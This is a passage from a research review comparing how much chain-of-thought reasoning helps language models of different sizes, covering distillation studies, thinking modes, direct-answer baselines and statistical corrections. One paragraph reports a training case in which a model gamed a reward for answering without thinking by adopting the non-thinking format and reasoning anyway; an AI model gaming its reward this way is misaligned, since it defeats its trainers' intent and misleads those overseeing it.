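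The student trained on answers is the fairer comparison. Training on 30 rationales gave higher scores than that, by 4.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.8 on OpenBookQA and 24.8 on QuaRel. The CommonsenseQA gain is about as large as its margin of error. QuaRel questions need a short chain of inference, which may be why rationales helped much more there.

When the teacher wrote a single rationale before each answer, its accuracy fell by 4.5 points on CommonsenseQA, 3.6 on QuaRel and 11.6 on OpenBookQA. A small model can therefore benefit from learning to write the kind of reasoning that lowers the accuracy of a model more than 100 times its size.

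The results were less favourable without an answer key, when the students learned from the teacher's wrong answers as well as its right ones. On CommonsenseQA, the student trained on answers alone scored 62.7%. The student trained on 30 rationales scored 64.7% when it wrote 30 rationales for each test question and took a vote. With only one rationale per test question, it scored 60.2%, 2.5 points below the student trained on answers alone. The same comparison on OpenBookQA showed a gap of 15.4 points.

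### How many rationales, and how small a student

Li and colleagues conclude that sampling many rationales per question is essential. Without an answer key or voting, the CommonsenseQA score rose from 53.0% with one sampled rationale to 58.3% with five and 60.2% with 30. The QuaRel score rose from 62.2% to 73.4%, and the OpenBookQA score from 39.0% to 44.4%. In the experiments with an answer key, sampling 50 rationales instead of 30 brought no clear improvement.

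On CommonsenseQA, though, a single rationale worked as well as 30 if it was the teacher's most probable one rather than a random sample. With the answer key, the single rationale gave 68.2% and the 30 samples gave 67.0%. The extra samples there may mostly have made up for the noise of random sampling. On the other two benchmarks, 30 samples were clearly better than the single most probable rationale.

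The researchers also tried to find out which rationales mattered by keeping an average of five per question, chosen for variety, for high probability or at random. Random selection did about as well as the others, and none matched using all 30 rationales.

On CommonsenseQA, OPT students of three sizes all did better when trained on rationales than when trained on answers. The smallest had 125 million parameters, one eight-hundredth of the 100 billion that the 2022 rule required. The paper graphs this comparison without listing the scores, so readers can see that rationales helped at every size but can't tell precisely how the benefit changed with size.

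Crowd workers compared rationales with the final answers hidden. They preferred the trained student's rationale to the untrained student's in 59% of cases. They preferred it to the rationale from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 47% of cases, which was not a significant difference. Yet GPT-3 usually answered more accurately. Li and colleagues saw many rationales that looked promising until the last few tokens gave a wrong answer.

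### A conflicting result on CommonsenseQA

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* reports a similar experiment in which training on answers alone easily outperformed training on rationales. The students were GPT-3 models of three sizes. The researchers prompted the teacher, the largest GPT-3, to think step by step, without giving it worked examples, and kept only rationales with correct answers.

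| Student | CommonsenseQA, answers only | CommonsenseQA, 1 rationale | StrategyQA, answers only | StrategyQA, 1 rationale | StrategyQA, up to 8 rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 0.3B | 51.7 | 32.7 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 70.9 | 43.1 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 76.2 | 56.8 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |

Training on rationales lowered the student models' scores on CommonsenseQA by 19 to 28 points, and the drop did not steadily grow or shrink with model size. On StrategyQA, scores fell by 8 to 10 points, and training on extra rationales recovered only part of the loss.

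Some of the student models' errors show how reasoning can lead a model away from an easy answer. One question asks what to call someone who isn't clever, bright or competent. A student model wrote that such a person is not effective, therefore not useful, therefore not needed, therefore not important, and chose "ineffectual". The answer key gives "stupid". The researchers suggest that a model trained only on answers has fewer chances to go wrong, because it has no intermediate steps where mistakes can compound.

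Neither that explanation nor the number of rationales accounts for the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Their student models also wrote intermediate steps, and a single good rationale was enough in their CommonsenseQA experiment.

The teachers are a more likely cause. The GPT-3 teacher, given only the instruction, answered about 60% of the CommonsenseQA training questions correctly, so filtering left the reasoning students without about 40% of the questions. The students trained on answers needed no teacher and could learn from all of them. Li and colleagues' teacher was given worked examples, and its rationales followed a short, regular form that was probably easier for a small student to learn.

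Date questions gave the opposite result. At 6.7 billion parameters, the student scored 60.4% when trained on one rationale per question and 14.4% when trained on answers. The corresponding scores were 38.7% and 31.5% at 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1% and 23.4% at 0.3 billion. Guessing gives about 17% on this multiple-choice version. Some of the largest student's success came from having seen the question templates in training. Its score with reasoning fell to 49.1% when the researchers kept each template entirely in either the training or the test set.

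The paper also tests open models, but their scores are hard to trust. The 700-million-parameter Flan-T5 scored 84.0% on CommonsenseQA before this training and about 67% after it, whether it was trained on rationales or on answers. The researchers used the same training settings for all the open models and suspect that those settings suited some of the models poorly.

### Learning from one's own reasoning

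Distillation may teach a student model how to reason, but it may also teach it facts it lacked, and the two benefits are hard to separate. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) avoids this problem by training a model on its own rationales. A 6-billion-parameter model writes rationales for CommonsenseQA questions, the researchers keep those that reach the right answer, and the model trains on them and tries again.

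STaR doesn't use a larger model to supply facts, so if a model trained this way outperformed the same model trained only on answers, that would be better evidence that it had learned to use reasoning. But the CommonsenseQA experiment tested only a 6-billion-parameter model, so it can show that a model of that size can learn this way, not how the benefit changes with size.

Selecting rationales by their final answer is also crude, because it keeps those that reach the right answer by luck. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, the researchers read the teacher's rationales for date questions and found that 28% of those with a correct answer had faulty reasoning.

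Distilling Step-by-Step (Hsieh et al., 2023) also trains a small model on a larger model's rationales. The small model learns to produce rationales and answers as separate tasks, and at test time it gives only the answer.

The method's results therefore can't show whether reasoning before an answer helps, since the student answers every test question directly. Any improvement comes from what the model learned during training. If such an improvement is real, the results of Li and colleagues are harder to interpret, because part of their students' advantage might have remained if the students had answered directly.

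### Llama 2 at two sizes

Ranaldi and Freitas (2024), in *Aligning Large and Small Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Before this training, an instruction to think step by step lowered the smaller model's CommonsenseQA score by 8.0 points and the larger one's by 2.6. On OpenBookQA, the scores fell by 4.1 and 1.2 points. Both scores fell by a little over a point on Social IQa, but rose by 2.2 and 4.8 points on PIQA.

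The teacher models were GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Student models trained on the teachers' step-by-step answers did better than those trained on the teachers' ordinary answers. Students also did better when the researchers removed wrong answers from the training data, and when the teacher came from the same model family as the student.

This fits the idea that small models can learn to use reasoning, but some of the scores for models without this training look wrong. The paper lists 68.2% on GSM8K for Llama 2 7B with an ordinary prompt, higher than the 65.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Both scores are far above PaLM 540B's direct score. The Llama models may have written out steps unprompted, but that wouldn't explain why the smaller one did better.

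### The same lessons at five sizes

The best way to compare sizes would be to train every model on the same questions, with answers from the same teacher, and vary only whether those answers contain reasoning. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) did this with five Qwen 2.5 models that had no earlier instruction tuning. The teacher was the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which was trained to write a long reasoning passage before answering when its thinking mode is on. It answered 1.3 million general questions twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. One copy of each student model was then trained on the answers with reasoning, and another on the answers without it.

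A separate large model checked each final answer against the answer key, which should have reduced the number of correct answers marked wrong because of bad formatting.

The researchers averaged scores on three general multiple-choice tests, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and a varied part of MMLU. The student model trained on reasoning scored 6.1 points lower than the one trained on ordinary answers at 0.5 billion parameters, but 8.1 points higher at 14 billion. The advantage appeared at smaller sizes in mathematics and on open-ended questions. When the students trained only on mathematics, reasoning helped on the general multiple-choice tests from 7 billion parameters up.

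This is better evidence of an effect of size than the comparisons between families, because the student models and their training match. It suggests that training a very small model to reason isn't always enough. It doesn't establish a minimum size, though, and the average includes MMLU questions that don't test common sense.

Li and colleagues found a benefit at 125 million parameters, a quarter of the size at which Boizard and colleagues found a loss, but they used very different training data. Li and colleagues trained OPT models on questions from the benchmark itself, with rationales of a few sentences. Boizard and colleagues trained Qwen models on general questions and had them reproduce long passages in which the teacher model repeatedly checked its answer. In one example about microwave antennas, the teacher model uses a whole paragraph to confirm a fact already given in the question.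 A small model may be able to learn short reasoning for a familiar task but not long reasoning for every task.

### Switching thinking on and off

Models with a thinking mode allow a closer comparison because researchers can test the same weights with thinking on and off. The difference in score is a gain as defined earlier, provided the model actually stops reasoning when thinking is off. Qwen 3 offers both modes at sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters.

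The Qwen3 models still differ in training as well as size, so comparing the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models does not isolate the effect of size. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that the models with up to 14 billion parameters acquired both modes by distillation from the family's flagship models. The 32-billion-parameter model is one of those flagships, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

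The tests closest to commonsense benchmarks measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) used three of them in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs up to four levels deep, such as what one person thinks another thinks. ToMATO uses conversations. ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, emotions and intentions, which makes it the most similar to Social IQa.

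| Benchmark | Qwen 3 8B, thinking off → on | Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 → 48.1 (−7.7) | 58.6 → 68.0 (+9.4) |
| ToMATO | 70.5 → 64.8 (−5.7) | 73.2 → 71.4 (−1.8) |
| ToMBench | 67.4 → 72.9 (+5.5) | 75.4 → 77.5 (+2.1) |

The smaller model gains more from thinking on ToMBench, while the larger one gains more, or loses less, on the other two benchmarks. The HiToM result probably reflects a length limit more than reasoning ability. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens, and a model still thinking at that point never answers. When they stopped the 8-billion-parameter model's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which turned a 7.7-point loss from thinking into a 14.8-point gain.

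Gong and colleagues interpret the pattern as a collapse caused by thinking too long. Long responses contained more errors, but harder questions also produced longer responses. For the Qwen models, running out of tokens is a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss.

They also found that, on the hardest HiToM questions, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 58 correctly in both modes, 39 only with thinking off and 49 only with thinking on. The break rate was therefore 40%, the share of questions answered correctly with thinking off that the model got wrong with thinking on. The net improvement was only 10 questions.

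Factual questions separate recall from inference more clearly. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested Qwen 3 at 8 and 14 billion parameters on SimpleQA and FRAMES. Both models learned their modes by distillation. SimpleQA questions each require one fact, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

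| Benchmark | Qwen 3 8B, thinking off → on | Qwen 3 14B, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 (−0.5) | 4.0 → 3.4 (−0.6) |
| FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 (+8.7) | 8.6 → 18.3 (+9.7) |

The gains were almost the same at 8 and 14 billion parameters, though those sizes are close together. Thinking roughly doubled accuracy when the model had to combine facts but had no effect when it had to recall a single fact. Zhao and colleagues argue that extra computation can help a model use information it already has, but can't supply an arbitrary fact it never learned.

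The contrast resembles the one between StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, but commonsense questions differ from those in both tests because they ask about ordinary facts that probably appear often in training data, and they come with a short list of options. Zhao and colleagues also told the models to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, thinking cut the smaller model's wrong answers from 77.1% to 30.0% of questions, mostly because the model declined to answer more often, which would not help on a test that requires a choice.

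Thinking helped more with interpreting everyday language in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), where it raised accuracy on figurative language at every tested Qwen 3 size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. But it also made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. A person who hears that some guests left usually infers that others stayed, but a model that reasons about the strict meaning of "some" may no longer make that inference.

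*IndicIFEval* (2026) tested Qwen 3 models on following instructions in 14 Indian languages. Thinking raised scores by roughly 5 to 8 points at most sizes, with no clear trend, but did not improve them for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Following instructions is very different from commonsense reasoning, but Boizard and colleagues measured a loss at nearly the same size, 0.5 billion, and both small models had been trained to reason using a much larger model.

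## Direct answers that already contain reasoning

When a model is asked for only the answer but writes out its reasoning anyway, its direct score already includes part of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gain is too small. Ariel and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which the control group also gets the treatment.

They examined 20 published comparisons and found only four in which the researchers had constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the researchers asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone, or just posed the question, and did not limit how much the model wrote. Wei and colleagues' 2022 prompts, which used answer-only examples, were unconstrained in this way. So were the prompts behind Meincke and colleagues' finding that models which don't reason unprompted gain most from reasoning prompts.

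### One set of questions, two baselines

To find out how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each model answered every question in three ways:

1. With chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt included "Let's think step by step."
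2. For the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer alone, without any working.
3. For the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

They repeated all this under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which varied the wording and layout, and averaged each model's gain over them.

One question was about dividing 10 by 2/3. Asked for only the final answer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model began by explaining that to divide by a fraction you multiply by its reciprocal, and went on for 84 tokens. When forced to answer at once, it gave the wrong answer, "10 × 3/2". With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote 218 tokens and gave the right answer, 3/2.

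The researchers called a requested answer long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on each mathematics benchmark and 32% were long on BIG-Bench Hard. The share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K.

Long answers don't always contain reasoning. Another language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short answers on each benchmark. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

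Accuracy showed the same split between long and brief answers. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of answers with chain of thought. On the questions they answered briefly, the rates for requested and forced answers were much closer, at 24.3% and 27.9%.

Small changes to the prompt affected how often models reasoned. When the prompt didn't mention showing working, every model's GSM8K answers were long. When it forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all the prompts.

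Because models differ so much in how often they reason unasked, the choice of baseline changes which ones appear to benefit most. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which gained more under each baseline. The order reversed for about a fifth of the pairs on each benchmark, from 18% on BIG-Bench Hard to 21% on MATH-500. Some of these reversals involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500 the order also reversed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines.

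The problem also affects models with a built-in thinking mode. The researchers compared how much eight such models gained on GSM8K from turning thinking on, and changing the baseline reversed the order of 11 of the 28 pairs.

### Correcting for long answers

Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and *F* its accuracy when forced to answer directly. Let *w* be the share of its requested answers that are long, written as a fraction. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested accuracy, *R*, is then a weighted average:

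*R* = *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

Subtracting this from *C* gives the gain over the requested baseline:

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*)

A model that never writes long answers keeps its whole gain, and one that always does appears to gain nothing. Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain, which estimates the gain over the requested baseline using only the forced-baseline gain and a count of answer lengths.

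They applied it to Qwen4-Max, a commercial Alibaba model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the model's score by 16.0 points over the forced baseline but only 2.7 over the requested one. When asked to answer directly, the model had given long answers 79% of the time, so the corrected gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is within the 95% range for the measured gain (1.5 to 3.9 points). The model was already writing out its reasoning in most of the requested answers, so the 2.7-point gain alone doesn't show that it hardly needs written reasoning.

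The estimate was less accurate on BIG-Bench Hard, at 9.9 points against a measured 8.0. Its assumptions are only roughly true. Many long answers contain no reasoning, and models wrote long answers more often on harder questions, so the two groups of questions differ in difficulty. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, the uncorrected forced-baseline gain ranked 84 of 406 model pairs differently from the requested-baseline gain, and the correction reduced that to 24. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48.

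### Do larger models gain more?

Ariel and colleagues used eight size series to retest the claim that larger models gain more. For each series, they fitted a line relating the gain to the number of doublings in parameter count. The table shows how many of the lines sloped upward.

| Benchmark | Series in which gain rose with size, requested baseline | Series in which gain rose with size, forced baseline |
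|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, the requested baseline supports the claim, but the forced baseline doesn't, since four out of eight is what chance would give. The results may differ because smaller models sometimes reasoned without being asked more often than larger ones, which lowered the smaller models' measured gains. In the Qwen 3.5 series, for example, 12.7% of the 9-billion-parameter model's requested MATH-500 answers were long, compared with 0.6% for the 35-billion-parameter model.

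The difference on BIG-Bench Hard may have more to do with formatting. Short answers reproduced 45 of the 68 reversals between pairs of models, while long answers reproduced only 27. The scoring rule behind these counts accepted only boxed answers, and requested short answers often lacked the box. Under a looser rule that also accepted unboxed answers, long answers reproduced nearly all the reversals.

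The counts are also crude. They record only the direction of each line, and judging by the list of models, most of the series seem to have had just two sizes. Two series seem to compare a standard Qwen model with one that has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it isn't obvious which model should count as larger.

The same retest gives little support to the older claim that chain-of-thought prompting hurts small models. For every combination of benchmark and baseline, the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series. But the retest included no model under 2 billion parameters, so it doesn't cover the sizes at which the 2022 losses were most common.

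Sprague and colleagues' contrast between symbolic and other tasks held up better. In BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues compared nine families of algorithmic tasks with twelve families of language tasks. The algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more under the requested baseline and 18.2 points more under the forced one. The language tasks are closer to common sense and include a version of the sports task. But the size comparison pools them with the algorithmic tasks, so it can't show whether the gain on language tasks changes with model size.

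### Why the requested baseline hides a rise with capability

Size is only a rough guide to a model's capability, so the researchers also related each model's gain to its direct accuracy. On MATH-500, models with 10 points more accuracy under the forced baseline gained about 10.7 points more over that baseline. Under the requested baseline, the same difference in accuracy went with only 0.3 points more gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 8.2 points for the forced baseline and 3.3 for the requested one. On GSM8K, 10 more points of accuracy went with 3.4 points more gain under the forced baseline but 3.2 points less under the requested one.

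Unrequested reasoning flattens the line because it raises a model's direct accuracy and lowers its gain. For example, two models might both score 30% when forced to answer without reasoning and 80% with chain of thought. The first never reasons unless asked, so its direct accuracy is 30% and its gain is 50 points. The second writes out reasoning for half the questions even when asked for a direct answer. If that reasoning is as good as its chain of thought, its direct accuracy is 55% and its gain is 25 points. The second model looks more capable and seems to benefit less from chain of thought, although the two are equally good at reasoning and at answering without it.

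This explains most of the flattening. The corrected gain reproduced between 79% and 102% of the difference between the baselines, depending on the benchmark.

However, the flattening is much weaker when the measure of capability doesn't depend on how a model answers these questions. Ariel and colleagues repeated the analysis with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Gains rose with the index under both baselines, but less steeply under the requested one. The difference in slope was clearly larger than chance only on BIG-Bench Hard. The requested baseline probably understates the benefit to stronger models, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

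### What carries over to commonsense questions

None of these benchmarks is a standard commonsense test. The closest may be HotpotQA, which the researchers ran after their other analyses to check whether the findings held. As on CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought prompting hardly helped on HotpotQA, where the median gain over the forced baseline was 0.7 points. HotpotQA is still an imperfect substitute because each question came with ten Wikipedia passages, while commonsense questions rely on what the model already knows.

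Switching the baseline reversed 21% of pairs on HotpotQA too, but the correction left 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it. Length is a poor sign of reasoning here because many answers are long names. Only a fifth of the answers over 16 tokens contained any reasoning. When gains are this small, almost any difference between two prompts can change the order of two models.

Two findings suggest that the commonsense studies contain less unrequested reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five example questions with answers but no reasoning before the test question, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Wei and colleagues used direct prompts of this kind, so their baseline, which only requested direct answers, may have worked almost as if it had forced them. In Sprague and colleagues' zero-shot experiments, direct answers to commonsense questions usually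 came too early in the response for much reasoning to precede them.

Forcing a direct answer by beginning the model's reply can change its score even when there is little reasoning to remove. One 35-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never wrote out its working when asked for only an answer, yet it scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when the researchers began its reply and 36.2% when they didn't. Three Mistral models scored 3 to 4 points lower on HotpotQA when forced. Fewer than 1% of their answers were long when they were asked for a direct answer without being forced, so lost reasoning can't be the main reason for the drop.

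### Models that keep reasoning when told not to

A second study, *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), includes StrategyQA. It tested six models with thinking controls, including three sizes of Qwen 3. With the models' thinking off, a judge model found visible inference in 99.7% of answers to open-ended mathematics problems, 45.6% to multiple-choice questions and 5.2% to yes/no questions. Telling the models to answer "directly without any reasoning" cut these shares to 62.0%, 5.4% and 0.1%.

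The answer format partly explains why direct answers contained reasoning. The researchers took numerical questions from two multiple-choice tests and rewrote them in other forms for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The model showed visible reasoning in 87% of its answers to the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 37% when it only had to judge whether a proposed answer was right and 90% when it had to produce the number itself.

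The next table shows how much this can distort a comparison of model sizes. Each cell gives, in order, the direct score, the score with chain-of-thought prompting, the gain, and the share of direct replies that contained only an answer. Thinking mode was off throughout.

| Benchmark and direct prompt | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no further instruction | 89.9 → 90.1 (+0.2), 0% | 93.4 → 94.2 (+0.8), 0% | 95.3 → 95.6 (+0.3), 0% |
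| GSM8K, told not to reason | 90.0 → 90.1 (+0.1), 0% | 44.4 → 94.2 (+49.8), 93% | 96.2 → 95.6 (−0.6), 0.5% |
| StrategyQA, no further instruction | 64.9 → 70.3 (+5.4), 92% | 71.3 → 75.7 (+4.4), 100% | 75.4 → 78.9 (+3.5), 69% |
| StrategyQA, told not to reason | 66.4 → 70.3 (+3.9), 100% | 72.1 → 75.7 (+3.6), 100% | 74.4 → 78.9 (+4.5), 100% |

On GSM8K, the middle model, with 32 billion parameters, appears to gain 49.8 points from reasoning, while the other two gain nothing. This is because it was the only model that usually followed the instruction not to reason. The other two still wrote out their working, so their results compare answers that already contain reasoning with answers that contain more of it.

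On StrategyQA, switching the direct prompt changed each model's gain by at most 1.5 points. The gain fell steadily with model size under the ordinary prompt, but the largest model gained most under the stricter one. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the test had 687 questions and each gain has a margin of error of about 5 points. Unrequested reasoning is also not the only difference between the prompts, since the 32-billion-parameter model gave bare answers with both and its score still changed by 0.8 points.

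Turning on the thinking mode helped more than the prompt did. Compared with the ordinary direct prompt, it raised StrategyQA scores by 7.3, 10.2 and 7.9 points for the smallest, middle and largest models.

Lei and colleagues also forced answers by writing the start of the model's reply. Average accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 9.2 points for the four models they could test this way, but that figure is misleading. A large part of the fall came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which left about 28% of its answer boxes empty, unclosed or unreadable. Most of the rest came from the forced test using a different mix of easy and hard questions for the two smaller Qwen models. When the earlier scores are reweighted to match that mix, forcing changes the accuracy of all three Qwen models by less than half a point. Requesting a direct answer and forcing one therefore seem to give similar accuracy on yes/no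 questions, at least for these models.

The researchers didn't cut the forced replies short after a few words, and some models reasoned after answering. On a StrategyQA question about whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, the largest Qwen 3 answered "yes". It then worked out that the crab's leg span was larger than the mattress and changed its answer to "no". The researchers scored only the first answer.

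Direct answers may contain reasoning more often on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, than on StrategyQA. Neither study tested this, and the nearest evidence comes from the social-science questions in MMLU, which have four options. With thinking off and no further instruction, visible reasoning appeared in 16% of answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, 11% from the 32-billion-parameter model and 50% from the largest model. Differences like these could create a false trend with model size or hide a real one.

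### Training and models that always think

Further training can add reasoning to direct answers. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning with thinking switched off raises accuracy largely because the model starts to think in that mode too. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) also describes an earlier case in which training gave a higher reward for correct answers without thinking. The model learned to get this reward by starting its replies in the non-thinking format and then reasoning anyway. A newer model may therefore have higher direct accuracy than an older one of the same size even if it is no better at answering without reasoning.

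Users can no longer turn off reasoning in some flagship models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to disable thinking. The lowest reasoning setting listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is "low", and Google doesn't allow users to turn thinking off for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Users can still turn thinking off in some smaller or cheaper models in the same product lines. Anthropic allows this for Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort settings, and OpenAI offers a "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol. A study of one of these product lines could therefore compare a small model with thinking off to a large one whose thinking is always on. The larger model would then appear to gain less from a reasoning prompt, regardless of the true effect of size.

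## Controls for comparing gains between model sizes

Even when no direct answer contains reasoning, a comparison between model sizes can mislead. Small models may score near chance and large ones near the maximum, and commonsense gains are often smaller than the sampling error. Some of these problems make the gain appear to grow with size and others make it appear to shrink, so they may not cancel out.

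### Scores near chance and unreadable answers

A model that guesses among five options scores about 20% with or without written reasoning. On 1,221 questions, its score will fall within 2.2 points of 20% about 95% of the time. If the smallest models in a series all guess, gains from written reasoning will stay near zero until a model is large enough to do the task. The size at which gains appear may therefore only be the minimum needed to do this benchmark, even if it looks like the minimum needed for reasoning.

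Researchers can leave a model size out of the trend when its scores with and without reasoning prompts both look like guessing. Judging by the score without reasoning alone would exclude real gains. For example, PaLM 8B scored at chance level on CommonsenseQA without reasoning, but 24.9% with it.

Unreadable answers can tilt the curve either way. If small models often fail to finish their reasoning, they show false losses and the gain appears to grow with size. If their direct answers are the unreadable ones, they show false gains and it appears to shrink. Let *r* be the share of answers that the program can read and *a* the accuracy among those answers, with subscripts for the direct (*D*) and reasoned (*C*) conditions. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the gain splits exactly into two parts:

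*G* = ½(*r*_C + *r*_D) × (*a*_C − *a*_D) + ½(*a*_C + *a*_D) × (*r*_C − *r*_D)

A gain or loss can be split into a part due to the content of the answers and a part due to whether the program could read them. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.4 points on CommonsenseQA, 0.7 from content and 5.7 from format.

This split still doesn't show what the unreadable answers would have been. Counting them all as right, then all as wrong, gives outer limits on the gain. For the same model, the true gain could be anywhere from −7.5 to +2.2 points, so even its sign is uncertain. It's better to recover the answers with a more tolerant scoring rule. Ariel and colleagues did this for three Mistral 3 models on BIG-Bench Hard, measuring gains over forced direct answers.

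| Model | Gain, strict format required | Gain, correct content accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.6 | 33.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 43.1 | 25.7 |

The strict rule increased the apparent fall in gain between the smallest and largest model from 8.1 points to 16.5. These models often gave a forced answer in a form the rule rejected, such as the text of an option without its letter. Large models also make format errors. A Qwen model with 125 billion parameters left out the required box in most of its direct answers on GSM8K, which raised its apparent gain from 56.8 points to 85.4.

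A demanding answer format can also lower accuracy itself, and may lower it more in small models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the harder method required a model to write the answer, while the easier one only required it to give the right option a higher probability than the others. The advantage of the easier method shrank significantly with model size in three of four tasks. The study didn't test chain-of-thought prompting, but if a reasoning prompt also asks for a harder answer format, the measured gain for small models will probably be too low.

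The simplest remedy is to end both conditions the same way. The researcher adds "The answer is" after the question or the reasoning, then takes the option letter with the highest probability, much as Lanham and colleagues did. This gives a readable answer every time. But small models without instruction tuning may not understand lettered options, so *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, allows scoring the text of each option instead. Such choices can greatly affect results. Published scores for Llama 2 13B on one science test, for example, ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. If a model series needs both formats, each model should at least use the same one with and without reasoning.

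### Models with few errors left to fix

A high direct score limits how many points a model can gain, so this ceiling makes the gain appear to shrink as model size increases. Dividing the gain by the share of wrong direct answers corrects for this. Another reasonable correction, used by Hu and Frank, is log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For PaLM on CommonsenseQA, the uncorrected gain and these two corrections give different results.

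| Measure of the gain | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Share of errors removed | 6.4% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Increase in log odds | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the gain shrinks by almost two-thirds in points and in log odds but rises slightly as a share of errors removed. The log-odds figure for the smallest model is hard to interpret because that model scored no better than guessing when it answered directly. Between the two larger models, the gain barely changes in log odds or as a share of errors removed, so the fall in points looks like a ceiling effect.

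The share of errors removed has its own bias, because it is a net figure. In terms of the fix rate *f*, the break rate *b* and direct accuracy *D*, it equals

*f* − *b* × *D*/(1 − *D*)

At 85% direct accuracy, the formula multiplies the break rate by 5.7, so a strong model can appear to benefit little even if reasoning fixes many of its errors. Reporting the fix rate *f* and the break rate *b* for every model size avoids this problem. These rates also need a baseline, because some answers will change whenever the prompt changes. Comparing two differently worded direct prompts shows how many answers change because of wording alone.

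### How large the sampling error is

Researchers can calculate the uncertainty of a gain from the fixes and breaks. Score each question 1 if reasoning fixed the answer, −1 if reasoning broke it and 0 if neither happened. The average of these scores is the gain, *G*. Let *F* and *B* be the shares of all questions that reasoning fixed and broke. The squared scores average *F* + *B*, so their variance is *F* + *B* − *G*², and with *n* questions the standard error is

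SE(*G*) = √[(*F* + *B* − *G*²)/*n*]

Miller (2024) recommends this kind of paired calculation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two prompts. The table applies it to the two invented models from the opening section, using the 1,221 questions in CommonsenseQA's validation set.

| Invented case | *F* | *B* | Gain | Standard error | 95% range |
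|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.1125 | 0.100 | 1.25 points | 1.3 points | −1.3 to 3.8 |
| Large model | 0.045 | 0.034 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | −0.5 to 2.7 |

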